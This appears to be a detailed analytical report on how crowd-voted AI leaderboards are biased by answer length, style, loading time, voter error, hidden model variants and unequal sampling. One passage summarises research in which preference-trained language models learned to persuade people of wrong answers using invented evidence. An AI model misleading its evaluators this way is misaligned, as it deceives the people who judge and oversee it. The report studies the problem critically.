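In 2024, Arena's coefficient for length was 0.249, while those for lists, headers and bold text were about 0.03 or less. If two models are equally strong and one gives an answer that is longer by one standard deviation, it should win about 56% of the time. This advantage equals 43 points, slightly more than the gap between the first and eighth models on the March 2026 Vision board.

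Style control changed the 2024 ranking noticeably. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models that had placed surprisingly high, fell below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On a subset of difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to tie for first place.

### Length in votes on images

*VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to 30,000 battles over images from 2024, and estimated separate coefficients for different kinds of question. The points and win rates below assume that the paper scaled the features as Arena does.

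| Kind of question | Coefficient for length | Worth of one standard deviation | Win rate between equal models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning | 0.46 | 80 points | 61% |
| Creative writing | 0.36 | 63 points | 59% |
| Humour | 0.30 | 52 points | 57% |
| All questions | 0.27 | 47 points | 57% |
| OCR | 0.25 | 43 points | 56% |
| Diagrams | 0.20 | 35 points | 55% |
| Homework | 0.19 | 33 points | 55% |
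| Identifying things or people | 0.17 | 30 points | 54% |

Length mattered most for captions, where the visitor asks only for a description of the image. Chou and colleagues suspect that this is because models can usually identify the main subject, so visitors choose by style instead. The votes fit that explanation, since visitors marked both answers as bad in only 11% of captioning battles, compared with 21% for OCR and 31% for homework. In terms of the vote model, both captions are usually acceptable, so style decides most of the battles.

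InternVL2, an open model, benefited from this. It ranked 9th of 17 overall, 7th for captioning, 10th for OCR and 11th for homework. On a separate set of 500 prompts, its answers averaged 515 tokens, the longest of the 16 models that Chou and colleagues tested, while GPT-4o's averaged 316. With style control on, InternVL2 dropped in most categories. Claude 3 Haiku, whose answers to the same prompts were the shortest at an average of 155 tokens, rose in most of them. A buyer who used the uncontrolled captioning ranking to choose a model for reading forms would have overrated InternVL2.

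The OCR coefficient of 0.25 is more troubling than the one for captions. A reader may reasonably prefer a fuller caption because no single caption is right. A scanned page contains only one text, so adding length to an answer does not make its digits more accurate. Length still had almost as much weight for OCR as for all questions together.

Part of this link between length and winning may be legitimate, because a model that skips the footnotes produces a shorter and worse transcription. The category is also much broader than transcription, since it includes any question that requires reading some text in the image. According to the supplement to *VisionArena*, 86% of the homework questions and 66% of the humour questions fell into it. Somebody who asks for an explanation of a meme may well want a long answer. The coefficient therefore shows that length is associated with winning when text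 is involved, but not how strong the association is for plain transcriptions.

Chou and colleagues also found that answers with more named entities, such as the names of people, places or organisations, won more often. The coefficient was 0.14 for OCR and 0.25 for identifying things in the image. An invented name counted the same as a correct one.

### Citations that don't support the claim

Citations let researchers check more directly whether voters reward substance or its appearance. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on 13 models that search the web and cite what they find. They added the number of citations to the rating model and found that answers with more citations won more often (coefficient 0.209).

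They then took about 800 conversations and had a language model compare each cited page with the claim it was meant to support. Citations that supported the claim had a coefficient of 0.29, and citations to irrelevant pages had nearly the same one, 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect on votes. The simplest explanation is that most voters saw the links but did not open them. A document answer that gives a page number for every figure could benefit in the same way, whether or not the figures are on those pages.

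These are correlations, as Miroyan and colleagues stress, and models that cite a lot may also write better answers for other reasons. The preference for more citations also doesn't seem to be universal. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons of scientific answers in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, made by 102 researchers who had access to the cited sources. One standard deviation more citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while a more varied set of sources raised it by 1.8. Length had no significant effect. The two groups of voters differed in expertise, in the questions they judged and in how easily they could check sources, so it isn't clear which of these explains the different results.

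Search Arena's voters were apparently less impressed by long answers when a question only asked for a fact. The coefficient for length was 0.156 for these questions, less than half of the 0.334 for all questions. Many questions about an invoice also ask only for a fact.

### How far style control helps

Defenders of arenas can reply that style control, which adds a few terms to a regression, already corrects for this. In the vote model, perfect style control would set s to 50%. In the example with a 30% detection rate, that would move A, the more accurate model, from 62 points behind B to 5 points ahead.

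A's lead would still be only 5 points, compared with 17 if voters noticed every error. Adjusting for style cannot recover the other 12 points, because they are lost to errors that voters didn't notice. Distinguishing A's 50.8% win rate from an even split would also take about 17,000 direct battles, compared with about 1,500 if voters noticed every error. If voters noticed no errors, the two models would tie under perfect style control, however much their accuracy differed.

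Suppose the bookkeeper votes for the tidy table with the wrong total, $4,718.50. The regression records a win for the model that produced it. With style control, that win raises the model's estimated strength slightly less, because the table is longer than the one-sentence answer and the regression already gave it a slightly better chance of winning. The adjustment would be the same if the table had the correct total, $4,178.50, because style control uses only features that a program can count, such as length, and doesn't check whether the total is right.

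Adjusting for style also misses any aspect of style that nobody has measured. Arena's four features don't include tables, for instance. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a later version that added the number of emojis and how positive or negative the tone was, after newer models had started to sound more emotional. Developers can change how their models write, so the list of features will probably never be complete.

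Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, tested a longer list of features on 137,293 French votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. In a regression that included all the features, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, and one standard deviation more length with 8% higher odds. A more varied vocabulary, which Arena's original method does not measure, was associated with 17% higher odds.

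The opposite danger, which Li and colleagues acknowledge, is that style control removes credit for real quality. Their example is a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and better. The regression can detect that longer answers tend to win but not why, so it attributes part of those wins to length. A model that always transcribes the whole page could therefore lose points to one that leaves out the small print.

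To check for this, Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with tests that don't use votes. If style control mainly removed bias, the controlled ranking should agree better with these tests, but it didn't. The raw ranking of 38 models had a correlation of 0.717 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The correlation fell to 0.703 with formatting controlled and to 0.635 with all the features controlled. Controlling for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven tests. The differences were small enough to be chance, so the comparison doesn't prove that style control does harm, but it also gives no evidence that a style-controlled ranking is closer to a ranking by ability.

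An experiment that changes an answer's style but not its content can separate the two explanations better than any regression. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to be longer, more technical, vaguer, more flattering or more list-like. Three people then judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, the added feature correlated at −0.12 with people's preferences, so readers slightly disliked it. Lists were probably an exception, since automated judges strongly favoured lists and people mostly agreed with them.

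This suggests that padding alone doesn't win votes, and that longer answers do well in arenas partly because of what they contain. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a machine's deliberate padding may be clumsier than a chatbot's natural wordiness, and study participants may read more closely than arena visitors.

The second round of the RSI Arena experiment shows how hard it is to tell from votes whether longer answers are better or just favored for their length. In the ratings with style control, the chatbot trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash started 207 points below NVIDIA's own version of the same model. After the agent saw the votes and retrained the chatbot, the gap shrank to 35 points, and the median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. The longer answers may really have been that much better, since 61 tokens is only a few sentences, or the style control may have removed too little of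 the advantage of length. More votes of the same kind would not settle this, but scoring the answers' content would help.

For this reason, Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and controlled rankings side by side. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Neither model was among the 38 with a matching entry in the Epoch index, so the tests could not show which position was more accurate. When a model moves that far, a buyer knows that its rank depends heavily on whether the ranking controls for style, and that the votes alone are a poor reason to choose it or rule it out.

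## How well voters judge

Voters can pass over the right answer because they are careless, lack the knowledge to judge, or are dishonest. A bookkeeper comparing two tables made from an invoice may choose the one with the wrong total without checking the invoice. Someone asking about a medicine may read both answers closely and still be unable to tell which is right. Someone who wants a particular model to win may vote for it regardless of what it wrote.

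Carelessness and lack of knowledge need different remedies. A trick question can expose a careless voter, but not an attentive one who doesn't know the answer. The two faults also harm a ranking differently, because careless errors are random, while voters who lack the same knowledge may all err in the same direction.

### What arenas know about their voters

Arenas record very little about the people who vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes Chatbot Arena's public log from 2023 and 2024, which mainly records the two models in each battle, the vote, the time, some facts about the conversation and a scrambled code for the voter's network address. The log contains nothing about the voter's age, job or knowledge of the subject. The code doesn't identify individual voters, since a whole office may share one address and one person may use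 several. By January 2024 the average user had cast fewer than three votes, which is too few to tell whether somebody votes well.

Visitors' prompts give the best clues about who they are. Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers who like trying new models, and 77% of the conversations were in English. In the 2025 votes that Jung and colleagues analysed, about 30% of the prompts concerned programming, so software developers are probably heavily over-represented. Visitors also asked 205 times how many r's there are in "strawberry", a well-known trap for chatbots that people use to test models rather than to get information. Developers are probably good at judging code, but not necessarily at judging answers to tax questions.

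For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States, whose backgrounds they knew, to compare 28 models. All three work for Prolific, which supplies paid participants for studies, so they have a commercial interest in showing that anonymous volunteers are not enough. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In the same age groups in Britain, it came second and tenth.

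Participants chose their own topics, so part of the shift may have occurred because a model was more accurate on the subjects that younger people raised. Any remaining shift must come from differences in taste or judgement, because whether an answer is correct does not depend on the reader's age.

### Checks against experts

Chiang and colleagues tested vote quality on 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and a weaker model, either Llama 2 13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo. They gave Berkeley graduate students the answers without the models' names. The students checked the facts using search engines and other sources, typically for three to five minutes per battle, and then chose the better answer.

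| Who agreed | Battles with Llama 2 13B | Battles with GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Voter and first expert | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Voter and second expert | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| The two experts | 89.8% | 79.4% |

Chiang and colleagues concluded that the votes were of decent quality. They attributed most of the disagreement between experts to questions that had no right answer. Voters agreed with the experts 5 to 10 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other, mostly because voters made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

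These percentages are less impressive than they look, because GPT-4 Turbo was by far the strongest of the three models and both voters and experts usually chose it. Against Llama, it won 81.2% of the time with voters and 89.4% with the first expert. Two people who picked it at those rates without reading anything would agree in 0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106, or about 75%, of battles. The voters and the first expert agreed in 72.8%. In the other three comparisons between voters and experts, agreement was about 5, 7 and 12 points above this baseline. The experts' agreement with each other was only 4 points above it in the GPT-3.5 battles and 11 points above it in the Llama battles. This calculation treats every verdict as a win or a loss. If the study counted ties separately, the baseline would be lower and the agreement more impressive.

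The win rates are more informative. Both experts chose GPT-4 Turbo more often than voters did, against both opponents. The votes put it about 254 points ahead of Llama on the arena scale, while the experts' choices imply leads of 329 and 370. Voters had the order right but understated the gap. That is reassuring for models hundreds of points apart, but buyers often choose between models separated by only a few dozen points.

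To check that Search Arena's visitors were not voting at random, Miroyan and colleagues had three experts review 100 votes. Excluding ties, the experts and voters agreed 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This suggests that the votes were not random, although with such a small sample the true agreement rate could easily be nine points higher or lower.

Neither figure measures how often voters were right. Suppose a voter and an expert each pick the correct answer 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Both are right in 64% of battles and both wrong in 4%, so they agree in 68%. A perfect expert and a voter who is right 68% of the time would also agree in 68%, as would two people who are each right only 20% of the time. If two people make exactly the same mistakes, they always agree, however often they are wrong. Ten colleagues who glanced at the tidy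 table would all report a total of $4,718.50. Agreement with someone who has checked the facts is therefore much better evidence than agreement among people who have only read the same two answers.

Low agreement doesn't prove bad judgement either, because careful people can disagree on matters of opinion. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) had four keen computer science students, with unlimited time, rate answers to questions such as how to improve the education system. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, depending on the models and on whether they were rating qualities such as reasoning or writing style.

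### Careless votes

The clearest sign of arbitrary voting is how people vote on greetings. In the 2025 data, voters chose a winner in 79% of battles where the prompt was only a greeting, compared with 72.5% of all battles, even though replies to a greeting usually differ much less. Jung and colleagues think many of the greeting votes are arbitrary and add noise to the ranking. Some voters may really have preferred the warmer reply. Greetings also make up only about 1% of the votes, so they have little effect on the ranking. But if people pick winners without much reason here, they may well do so on other prompts, where it is harder to see.

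To estimate how careless votes could affect a ranking, Zhao and colleagues treated about 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models as correct, replaced some with random votes and recomputed the ranking. With 10% random votes, Llama 2 13B rose from 39th to 34th and Mistral 7B fell from 36th to 41st, while Llama 2 7B stayed 21st. With 5% or fewer, none of the three moved more than two places. Together, the three models appeared in less than 10% of the battles, and a model's rank is easier to change when it has few votes. Nobody knows what share of real votes is careless, so 10% is an assumption.

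Careless votes are hard to remove because they look like honest differences of taste. Chiang and colleagues designed a test that compares each user's votes with how earlier users voted on the same pairs of models. They tried it on 25 users who had entered repetitive or meaningless prompts and 25 ordinary users. At the stricter of two settings, it caught 13 of the first group and wrongly flagged one ordinary user. The test also can't detect a mistake that most voters make, because earlier users will have made it too.

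### Dishonest votes

Model makers have a commercial reason to want a higher rank. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated several kinds of manipulation on a public set of more than 100,000 LMArena votes covering 55 models. Nearly every model they tested could gain places, with rises of up to 15 or 20 from a single strategy and up to 45 from a combination.

In the simulations, the manipulator could cast up to about 10% as many votes as the data set contained, which would be a very large number on a board with millions. Moving a model up two or three places often took less than 2%. The simulations show that a high rank could come from votes that have nothing to do with the answers, but they don't show that anybody has manipulated the live site on this scale. Arena has defences against bots and limits how many votes one address can cast in a day.

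### Random errors and shared errors

Suppose model A would win 60% of its battles against model B if everybody judged well, which is a lead of 70 points. If 20% of the votes are coin flips instead, then in every 100 battles A wins 48 of the 80 considered votes and 10 of the 20 coin flips. Its win rate falls to 58% and its lead to 56 points. Other gaps on the board shrink similarly, so the order stays the same. More votes make up for the loss. Distinguishing A's win rate from an even split now takes about 150 battles rather than 100.

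The same reasoning explains why models changed rank in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. Random votes tend to pull all the scores together without favouring any model, but chance can easily swap two neighbouring models that have similar scores and few votes.

A mistake that most voters share can instead reverse the ranking. Suppose A's 60% win rate comes from 20 battles in every 100 in which A answers correctly but with a caveat and B answers wrongly in a confident tone. In the other 80, the two are equally good and split the votes. Voters who notice every error give A all 20 of the first group and 40 of the second. If 80% of voters mistake the confident answer for the correct one, A wins only 4 of the first 20 battles and 44 of the 100 overall, which puts it 42 rating points behind B.

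| How people vote | A's win rate | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone notices B's errors | 60% | 70 |
| 20% of all votes are coin flips | 58% | 56 |
| Nobody notices B's errors, and voters guess in those battles | 50% | 0 |
| 80% of voters take B's errors for the right answer | 44% | −42 |

More votes can't correct a mistake that voters share, like the one in the last row. They only narrow the confidence interval around A's 44%, which makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

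When voters miss an error, the order reverses only if something about the wrong answer also attracts votes, as the third row shows. The obvious candidates are a confident tone and fluent writing, and researchers have tested whether these make errors harder to notice.

### Whether people notice errors in fluent text

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of paid crowdworkers mark errors in AI-written text and another rate its overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because the crowdworkers gave lower ratings to planted answers that belonged to a different question more than 97% of the time.

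In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write either assertively or cautiously. The researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves and compared their findings with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive text. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer.

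Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect of training a model on people's preferences. They trained a scoring program on Chatbot Arena votes to predict which answers people like, then tuned a small language model to produce answers that scored well. The model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. People had the passage and three minutes to decide whether the model's choice was right.

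They accepted 46.7% of the wrong answers before this training and 70.2% after it, although the model was hardly any more accurate. The tuned model argued better for wrong answers, with more consistent reasoning and more convincing invented evidence. In a similar experiment on computer programs, using a different score, people accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs before training and 47.9% after it. These evaluators were experienced programmers who had ten minutes per program and could run the code.

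The evaluators could earn a bonus for correct judgements and used their time, so they were not simply careless. In one version of the passage task, which used a scoring program trained on other people's judgements of such arguments, they got 58.5% of their verdicts wrong. That is worse than chance, so the errors must have leaned in one direction. When Wen and colleagues trained the model on correctness instead, it misled people far less often.

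The models in both studies are old and weak by current standards, and three minutes is too short to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens properly. A stronger model makes fewer errors, though the remaining errors may be harder to see. An arena visitor with a long document is in much the same position as Wen and colleagues' evaluators, but receives no bonus.

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited a language model that runs on Apple devices. A program tried to tell the model's confident wrong answers from its confident right ones, using only the surface features a user can see. Given one of each, it would identify the wrong one about 55% of the time, which the researchers judged equivalent to guessing. A voter who goes by how an answer looks would presumably do no better. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), human evaluators often skimmed or matched keywords instead of checking the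 reasoning, and struggled to spot logical contradictions.

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants answered questions with a chatbot's help. Those who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot's first answer was right and worse when it was wrong. Scepticism and digital literacy helped people find the correct answer when the chatbot misled them. Arena's enthusiasts may be very digitally literate, but it is less clear that they are sceptical.

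Voters have become harder to please over time. Chen and colleagues tracked votes on pairs of unchanged models between May 2023 and August 2024. In the 14 pairs that met often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and voters who stayed on the site also became harsher. During 2024, though, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner didn't change. This suggests that voters did not become less attentive as the crowd changed, which counts in the arena's favour. But it gives no sign that they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, since the stronger model should then have won more often.

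### The person who asked the question

Defenders of arenas can reply that outside experts are the wrong standard. Miroyan and colleagues argue that only the person who wrote a prompt knows what they meant by it. An expert who sees "summarise this invoice" can't know that the bookkeeper who wrote it only wanted the due date, and may prefer a fuller answer that the bookkeeper didn't need. The asker's verdict on whether an answer was useful should usually count for more than anyone else's.

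The person asking sometimes also knows the subject best. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) examines 50 conversations from an international study in which people chatted with AI models and compared their answers. One user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up, and caught it faster than most fact-checkers could have.

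But people often ask a question because they don't know the answer. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found 12 responses that made factual claims, and nine of them contained at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a figure that was slightly off or an invented book by a real author. Two users picked the option with the most mistakes. Another asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and dismissed the correct answers as propaganda. The sample is tiny, but these users probably cared about the truth. In the same study, 1,500 participants were asked how an AI should behave, and 49% asked for truthfulness, more than for any other quality.

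The person who asked a question has a clear advantage in judging whether an answer gives them what they wanted, but not in judging whether it is true. Questions about an uploaded document are a partial exception, because the asker has the evidence on the screen. A bookkeeper can catch swapped digits in an invoice total by looking at the invoice again, which requires no expertise. Checking a transcription of the whole page takes far more patience.

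## Waiting time, model versions and unequal sampling

Arenas have had trouble showing both answers under the same conditions, which a fair comparison requires. Even a voter who checks every figure can choose the wrong answer if the right one hasn't loaded yet. Arenas have also had trouble ensuring that the winning model is the one buyers can later use.

### When one answer arrives first

OCR Arena's makers announced their site in November 2025 on Hacker News, a forum for programmers (*Show HN*; kbyatnal, 2025). One reader who had encountered a slow model asked whether people were rating speed as well as quality. The developer andrewlu0 replied that ideally they would rate only quality, but that loading time was probably biasing some of the results. Another reader said an easy fix would be to wait for the slower model and show both answers together.

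A model might lose a vote because it answers slowly. A bookkeeper who finds the total in the first transcription has no reason to wait for the second. If the site accepts a vote at that point, the slower model loses even though nobody read its answer. One visitor to OCR Arena complained that the mobile version offered a vote for the first model before showing the second one's output. Another was still waiting for one of the models after about five minutes. The developers wondered whether traffic from the announcement had caused the delay. If so, the delay had little to do with how well the model reads.

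In a later copy of the rankings, Codesota's *OCR Arena: Speed vs Quality*, slower models tended to score higher, so slowness may appear to do no harm. The rank correlation between waiting time and score is about 0.82 across all 18 entries. The leader, Gemini 3 Preview, took 39.2 seconds a page. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the slowest at 46.6 seconds and came third, while DeepSeek OCR was the fastest at 3.5 seconds and came last.

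This doesn't measure the bias, because the slow entries are mostly large general models and the fast ones are mostly small models built for OCR. Suppose each doubling of the wait lowered a model's score by 30 points. Gemini 3 Preview would then have lost about 105 points relative to DeepSeek OCR. Its lead in the table is 386 points, and nobody could tell from the table that it would have been about 491 without the penalty. Measuring the effect requires showing the same answer at different speeds.

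### The same text at two speeds

Compar:IA, the French government's arena, unintentionally ran something close to this experiment. From March 2026, it saved money by storing answers to common prompts, such as a request for the capital of France. When a model already had a stored answer to a prompt, the software chose at random whether to replay it or have the model write a new one. New answers appeared on screen as the model wrote them. The developers wanted replays to look the same, but a bug cut the pauses short. Half of the replays finished within 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for new answers.

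*Worth the Wait* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found 265 texts that had received votes both when visitors watched them being written and when they appeared at once, as replays. Excluding ties, the same text won 57% of its votes when visitors watched it being written and 29% when it was a replay, a difference of roughly 200 points on the arena scale. Voters could also label their choice, and they called the same text incorrect 7 percentage points more often when it was a replay, even though its words, and therefore its correctness, had not changed.

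Text that appears all at once does badly in the arena, although *compar:IA* (2026), a paper by the arena's designers, warned that faster answers might seem more fluent or reliable. The reason isn't clear. Visitors may think that less work went into instant text, or they may find text easier to follow when it appears gradually.

The finding may not carry over to scanned pages, because it comes from text chats, and ten prompts accounted for 62% of the answers that could have been replays. A typed question about capitals is not a valid substitute for a task that involves reading an invoice.

 

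Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison using transcriptions, but an OCR model that returns a whole page all at once could plausibly be at the same disadvantage.

Chen and colleagues studied the separate case of slow answers that visitors watch being written. They used busy days at the companies that run the models, when all of a model's answers slow down, whatever the question. Doubling the wait changed an answer's chance of winning by somewhere between −5.4 and +1.4 percentage points, so there may be no effect. But the lower end of that range would put one of two equal models about 38 points behind the other, nearly the gap between first and eighth place on the March Vision board.

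Laboratory studies disagree about whether a longer wait makes people judge a system more or less favourably. NYU's *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better* describes an experiment in which people seemed to take a chatbot's longer wait as a sign of reflection. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), longer delays made animated characters seem less competent, and 31 of 54 participants favoured the ones that replied after 1.5 seconds. The setting probably matters a great deal, because a pause is more awkward in a spoken conversation than before a written answer.

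Showing both answers at the same time would remove the difference in waiting time, whichever way that difference affects votes, but every user would have to wait for the slower model. On Compar:IA, doubling the wait lowered the share of visitors who asked a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from 23%. Speed matters to a firm with 50,000 invoices to process, but a separate column for seconds per page would be more useful to it than a score that mixes speed with quality.

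Arena has published very little about how it handles speed. In May 2026, it began correcting for the left-hand position and for models from the same company, but listed no correction for waiting time. That month it also described Max, its tool for choosing a model for each request, as "latency-controlled", so the company knows that its users care about waiting.

### One name, several models

The Bradley–Terry model gives each name on the board one fixed strength. Suppose a company improves the model behind a name halfway through the voting, raising its strength from 1250 to 1300. Against opponents rated 1275, the old version wins 46.4% of its battles and the new one 53.6%. Together they win half, so the board shows about 1275. With enough votes, the margin of error might shrink to 6 points, and the interval from 1269 to 1281 would then exclude the true strengths of both versions.

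Model names often stay the same when the model behind them changes. The programmer Willison (2025) reported that OpenAI had updated the model behind "chatgpt-4o-latest", a name that developers write into their own software. The leaderboard entry carried a date, but a firm that used the undated name would get whichever version OpenAI had most recently assigned to it. In March 2026 Arena gave an older version of the image model grok-imagine-image a dated name and gave the plain name to its successor. Four months later it restricted the scores of claude-fable-5 on the Vision and Document boards to votes cast since 1 July, without giving a reason.

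Users can now choose how long many models reason before answering, and Codesota's copy of the OCR Arena table lists four models at two settings each.

| Model | Reasoning | Score | Win rate | Seconds per page | Battles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Medium | 1618 | 69.7% | 18.9 | 890 |
| Opus 4.5 | Low | 1647 | 67.7% | 18.5 | 959 |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium | 1595 | 67.2% | 35.9 | 137 |
| GPT-5.2 | None | 1538 | 62.2% | 15.0 | 148 |
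| GPT-5.1 | Medium | 1574 | 60.3% | 18.8 | 1,589 |
| GPT-5.1 | Low | 1527 | 55.9% | 8.7 | 1,683 |
| GPT-5 | Medium | 1466 | 46.1% | 35.0 | 1,587 |
| GPT-5 | Low | 1467 | 44.4% | 15.8 | 1,587 |

Only GPT-5.1's difference in win rates is unlikely to be due to chance. A buyer who saw its score of 1574 and then ran it at the cheaper setting would get a model that scored 47 points lower. GPT-5 took more than twice as long at the medium setting and scored no higher. The extra reasoning may not have helped it read, or it may have helped but impatient voters cancelled the gain, and the votes can't be used to tell which. Arena now puts the setting in many model names, such as gpt-6-astra-max, but readers still have to notice it and use the same one.

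Arena's rules of April 2026 allowed a company to choose a system prompt, the hidden standing instructions that a model receives before the visitor's question. A later version of the rules does not mention this. If a company uses the prompt to request neat tables and a buyer's software doesn't send it, the buyer will get different answers from the ones people voted on.

Image size is another hidden setting for scans. An A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch is about 3,500 pixels tall, and a printed digit is perhaps 30. If a service shrinks the page to 1,000 pixels before the model receives it, the digit is less than 9 pixels tall and a 3 starts to look like an 8. Arena's evaluation rules contain nothing about resizing. A model might therefore misread an invoice in the arena but read it correctly in the buyer's system, or the reverse.

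### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known case of a ranked model differing from the released one came in April 2025, when Meta launched Llama 4. One of its models, Maverick, reached second place on LMArena. The Verge's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming* reports that researchers then found a note in Meta's documentation saying the arena version was an "experimental chat version" that Meta had optimised for conversation. That version was not available to the public.

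LMArena responded by releasing more than 2,000 of the model's battles. In these, the model gave longer and more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and promised to update its rules. LMArena also tested the version that Meta had released, which came 32nd, according to Techedt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

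Somebody who chose Maverick because it ranked second therefore got a model that voters ranked 30 places lower. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results had been "fudged a little bit". He also said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

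### Why the best of many scores is too high

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, published at the end of April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited 2 million arena battles and 243 models. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models in the arena and had complained that one appeared too rarely. The team found that some companies tested many unreleased variants at once under codenames and could withdraw those they didn't want without any score becoming public. Meta had 27 variants in the main arena shortly before Llama 4 came out that April, or 43 counting the vision board. Google had 10 in the main arena in the first quarter of the year.

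The best of many measured scores is too high on average, even if the variants are identical. Each score is the variant's true strength plus some luck, and the top-scoring variant has usually had good luck. On the March Vision board, a model with 1,333 votes had a margin of error of 16 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 8. If a company tests two identical variants with that many votes each, the higher score will be about 5 points too high on average. The excess is about 13 points with 10 variants and about 16 with 27.

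Singh and colleagues tried this on the live site with two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, one of Cohere's models. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Arena, then called LMArena, replied that the confidence intervals overlapped and that the gap was statistical noise. That is true, but a company exploits this noise when it tests many variants and keeps the highest score.

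The two sides also disagreed about how much a company could gain. Singh and colleagues reported simulated gains of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another, which are hard to reconcile. Arena objected that such numbers depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had assumed. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The calculation above gives about 12 points for that case, so Arena's figure looks right as an estimate of the gain from luck.

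Arena also argued that the excess disappears as new votes arrive. This is true of excess caused by luck. If the best of 27 variants starts out 16 points too high on 1,333 votes and then collects 12,000 new ones, its pooled score is less than 2 points too high.

But variants are rarely identical. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B. Cohere's internal tests had rated them about equally, but they scored 1097 and 1059. Some of that gap may also be luck. If the rest reflects a real difference in voter preference, more votes will confirm it. A company could have 27 variants that read invoices equally well and differ only in tone, and release the one that voters like best. Its higher score would correctly reflect that preference, but it would not read invoice totals any more accurately than the other variants.

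Arena regards this kind of selection as a benefit, because it helps companies find their best models. In its first public reply, Arena stressed that it publishes a score only for the model that a company releases. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, pointed out that this doesn't address the cherry-picking, since the company can see all the scores before deciding what to release. He asked for a note beside each leading model with the number of variants its maker had tried and their scores.

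### More battles for some models than others

Arena also showed some companies' models far more often than others. Singh and colleagues estimated that on the busiest days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of all battles, while no model from the small company Reka exceeded 3.3%. Arena said it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience.

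Unequal sampling can change a model's score as well as its margin of error, because in practice the score depends on which opponents the model meets and what visitors ask. If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, only the margin of error would change. Ten times as many votes would make a model's interval about three times narrower without pushing its score up or down. Fleisig and colleagues found in simulations that adding ten copies of one well-chosen model could lift a different model by up to 15 places, although 1 to 7 was more typical.

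In July 2025 Arena began to give less weight to battles between models that are often paired. This keeps popular pairings from dominating the fit, but it widens the intervals, especially on boards with fewer votes, such as Vision. Reweighting also can't make up for the votes that retired models are missing.

Singh and colleagues counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing in battles without any announcement, while the official list of retired models had 47 names. This affected 88% to 89% of openly available models and 80% of proprietary ones. A retired model's record is based on the prompts users sent while it was active, and those prompts change over time. For example, the share of prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024.

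To test the effect of this, the researchers simulated four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. When visitors moved from the first task to the second and D stayed in the arena, the ranking reflected both tasks. When D retired before the change, B kept the credit for its early wins and never faced D on the second task, where D was stronger. The final order of the models was quite different from the order when D stayed. An image leaderboard could go wrong in the same way if a model that reads documents well retired while most visitors were still asking for captions.

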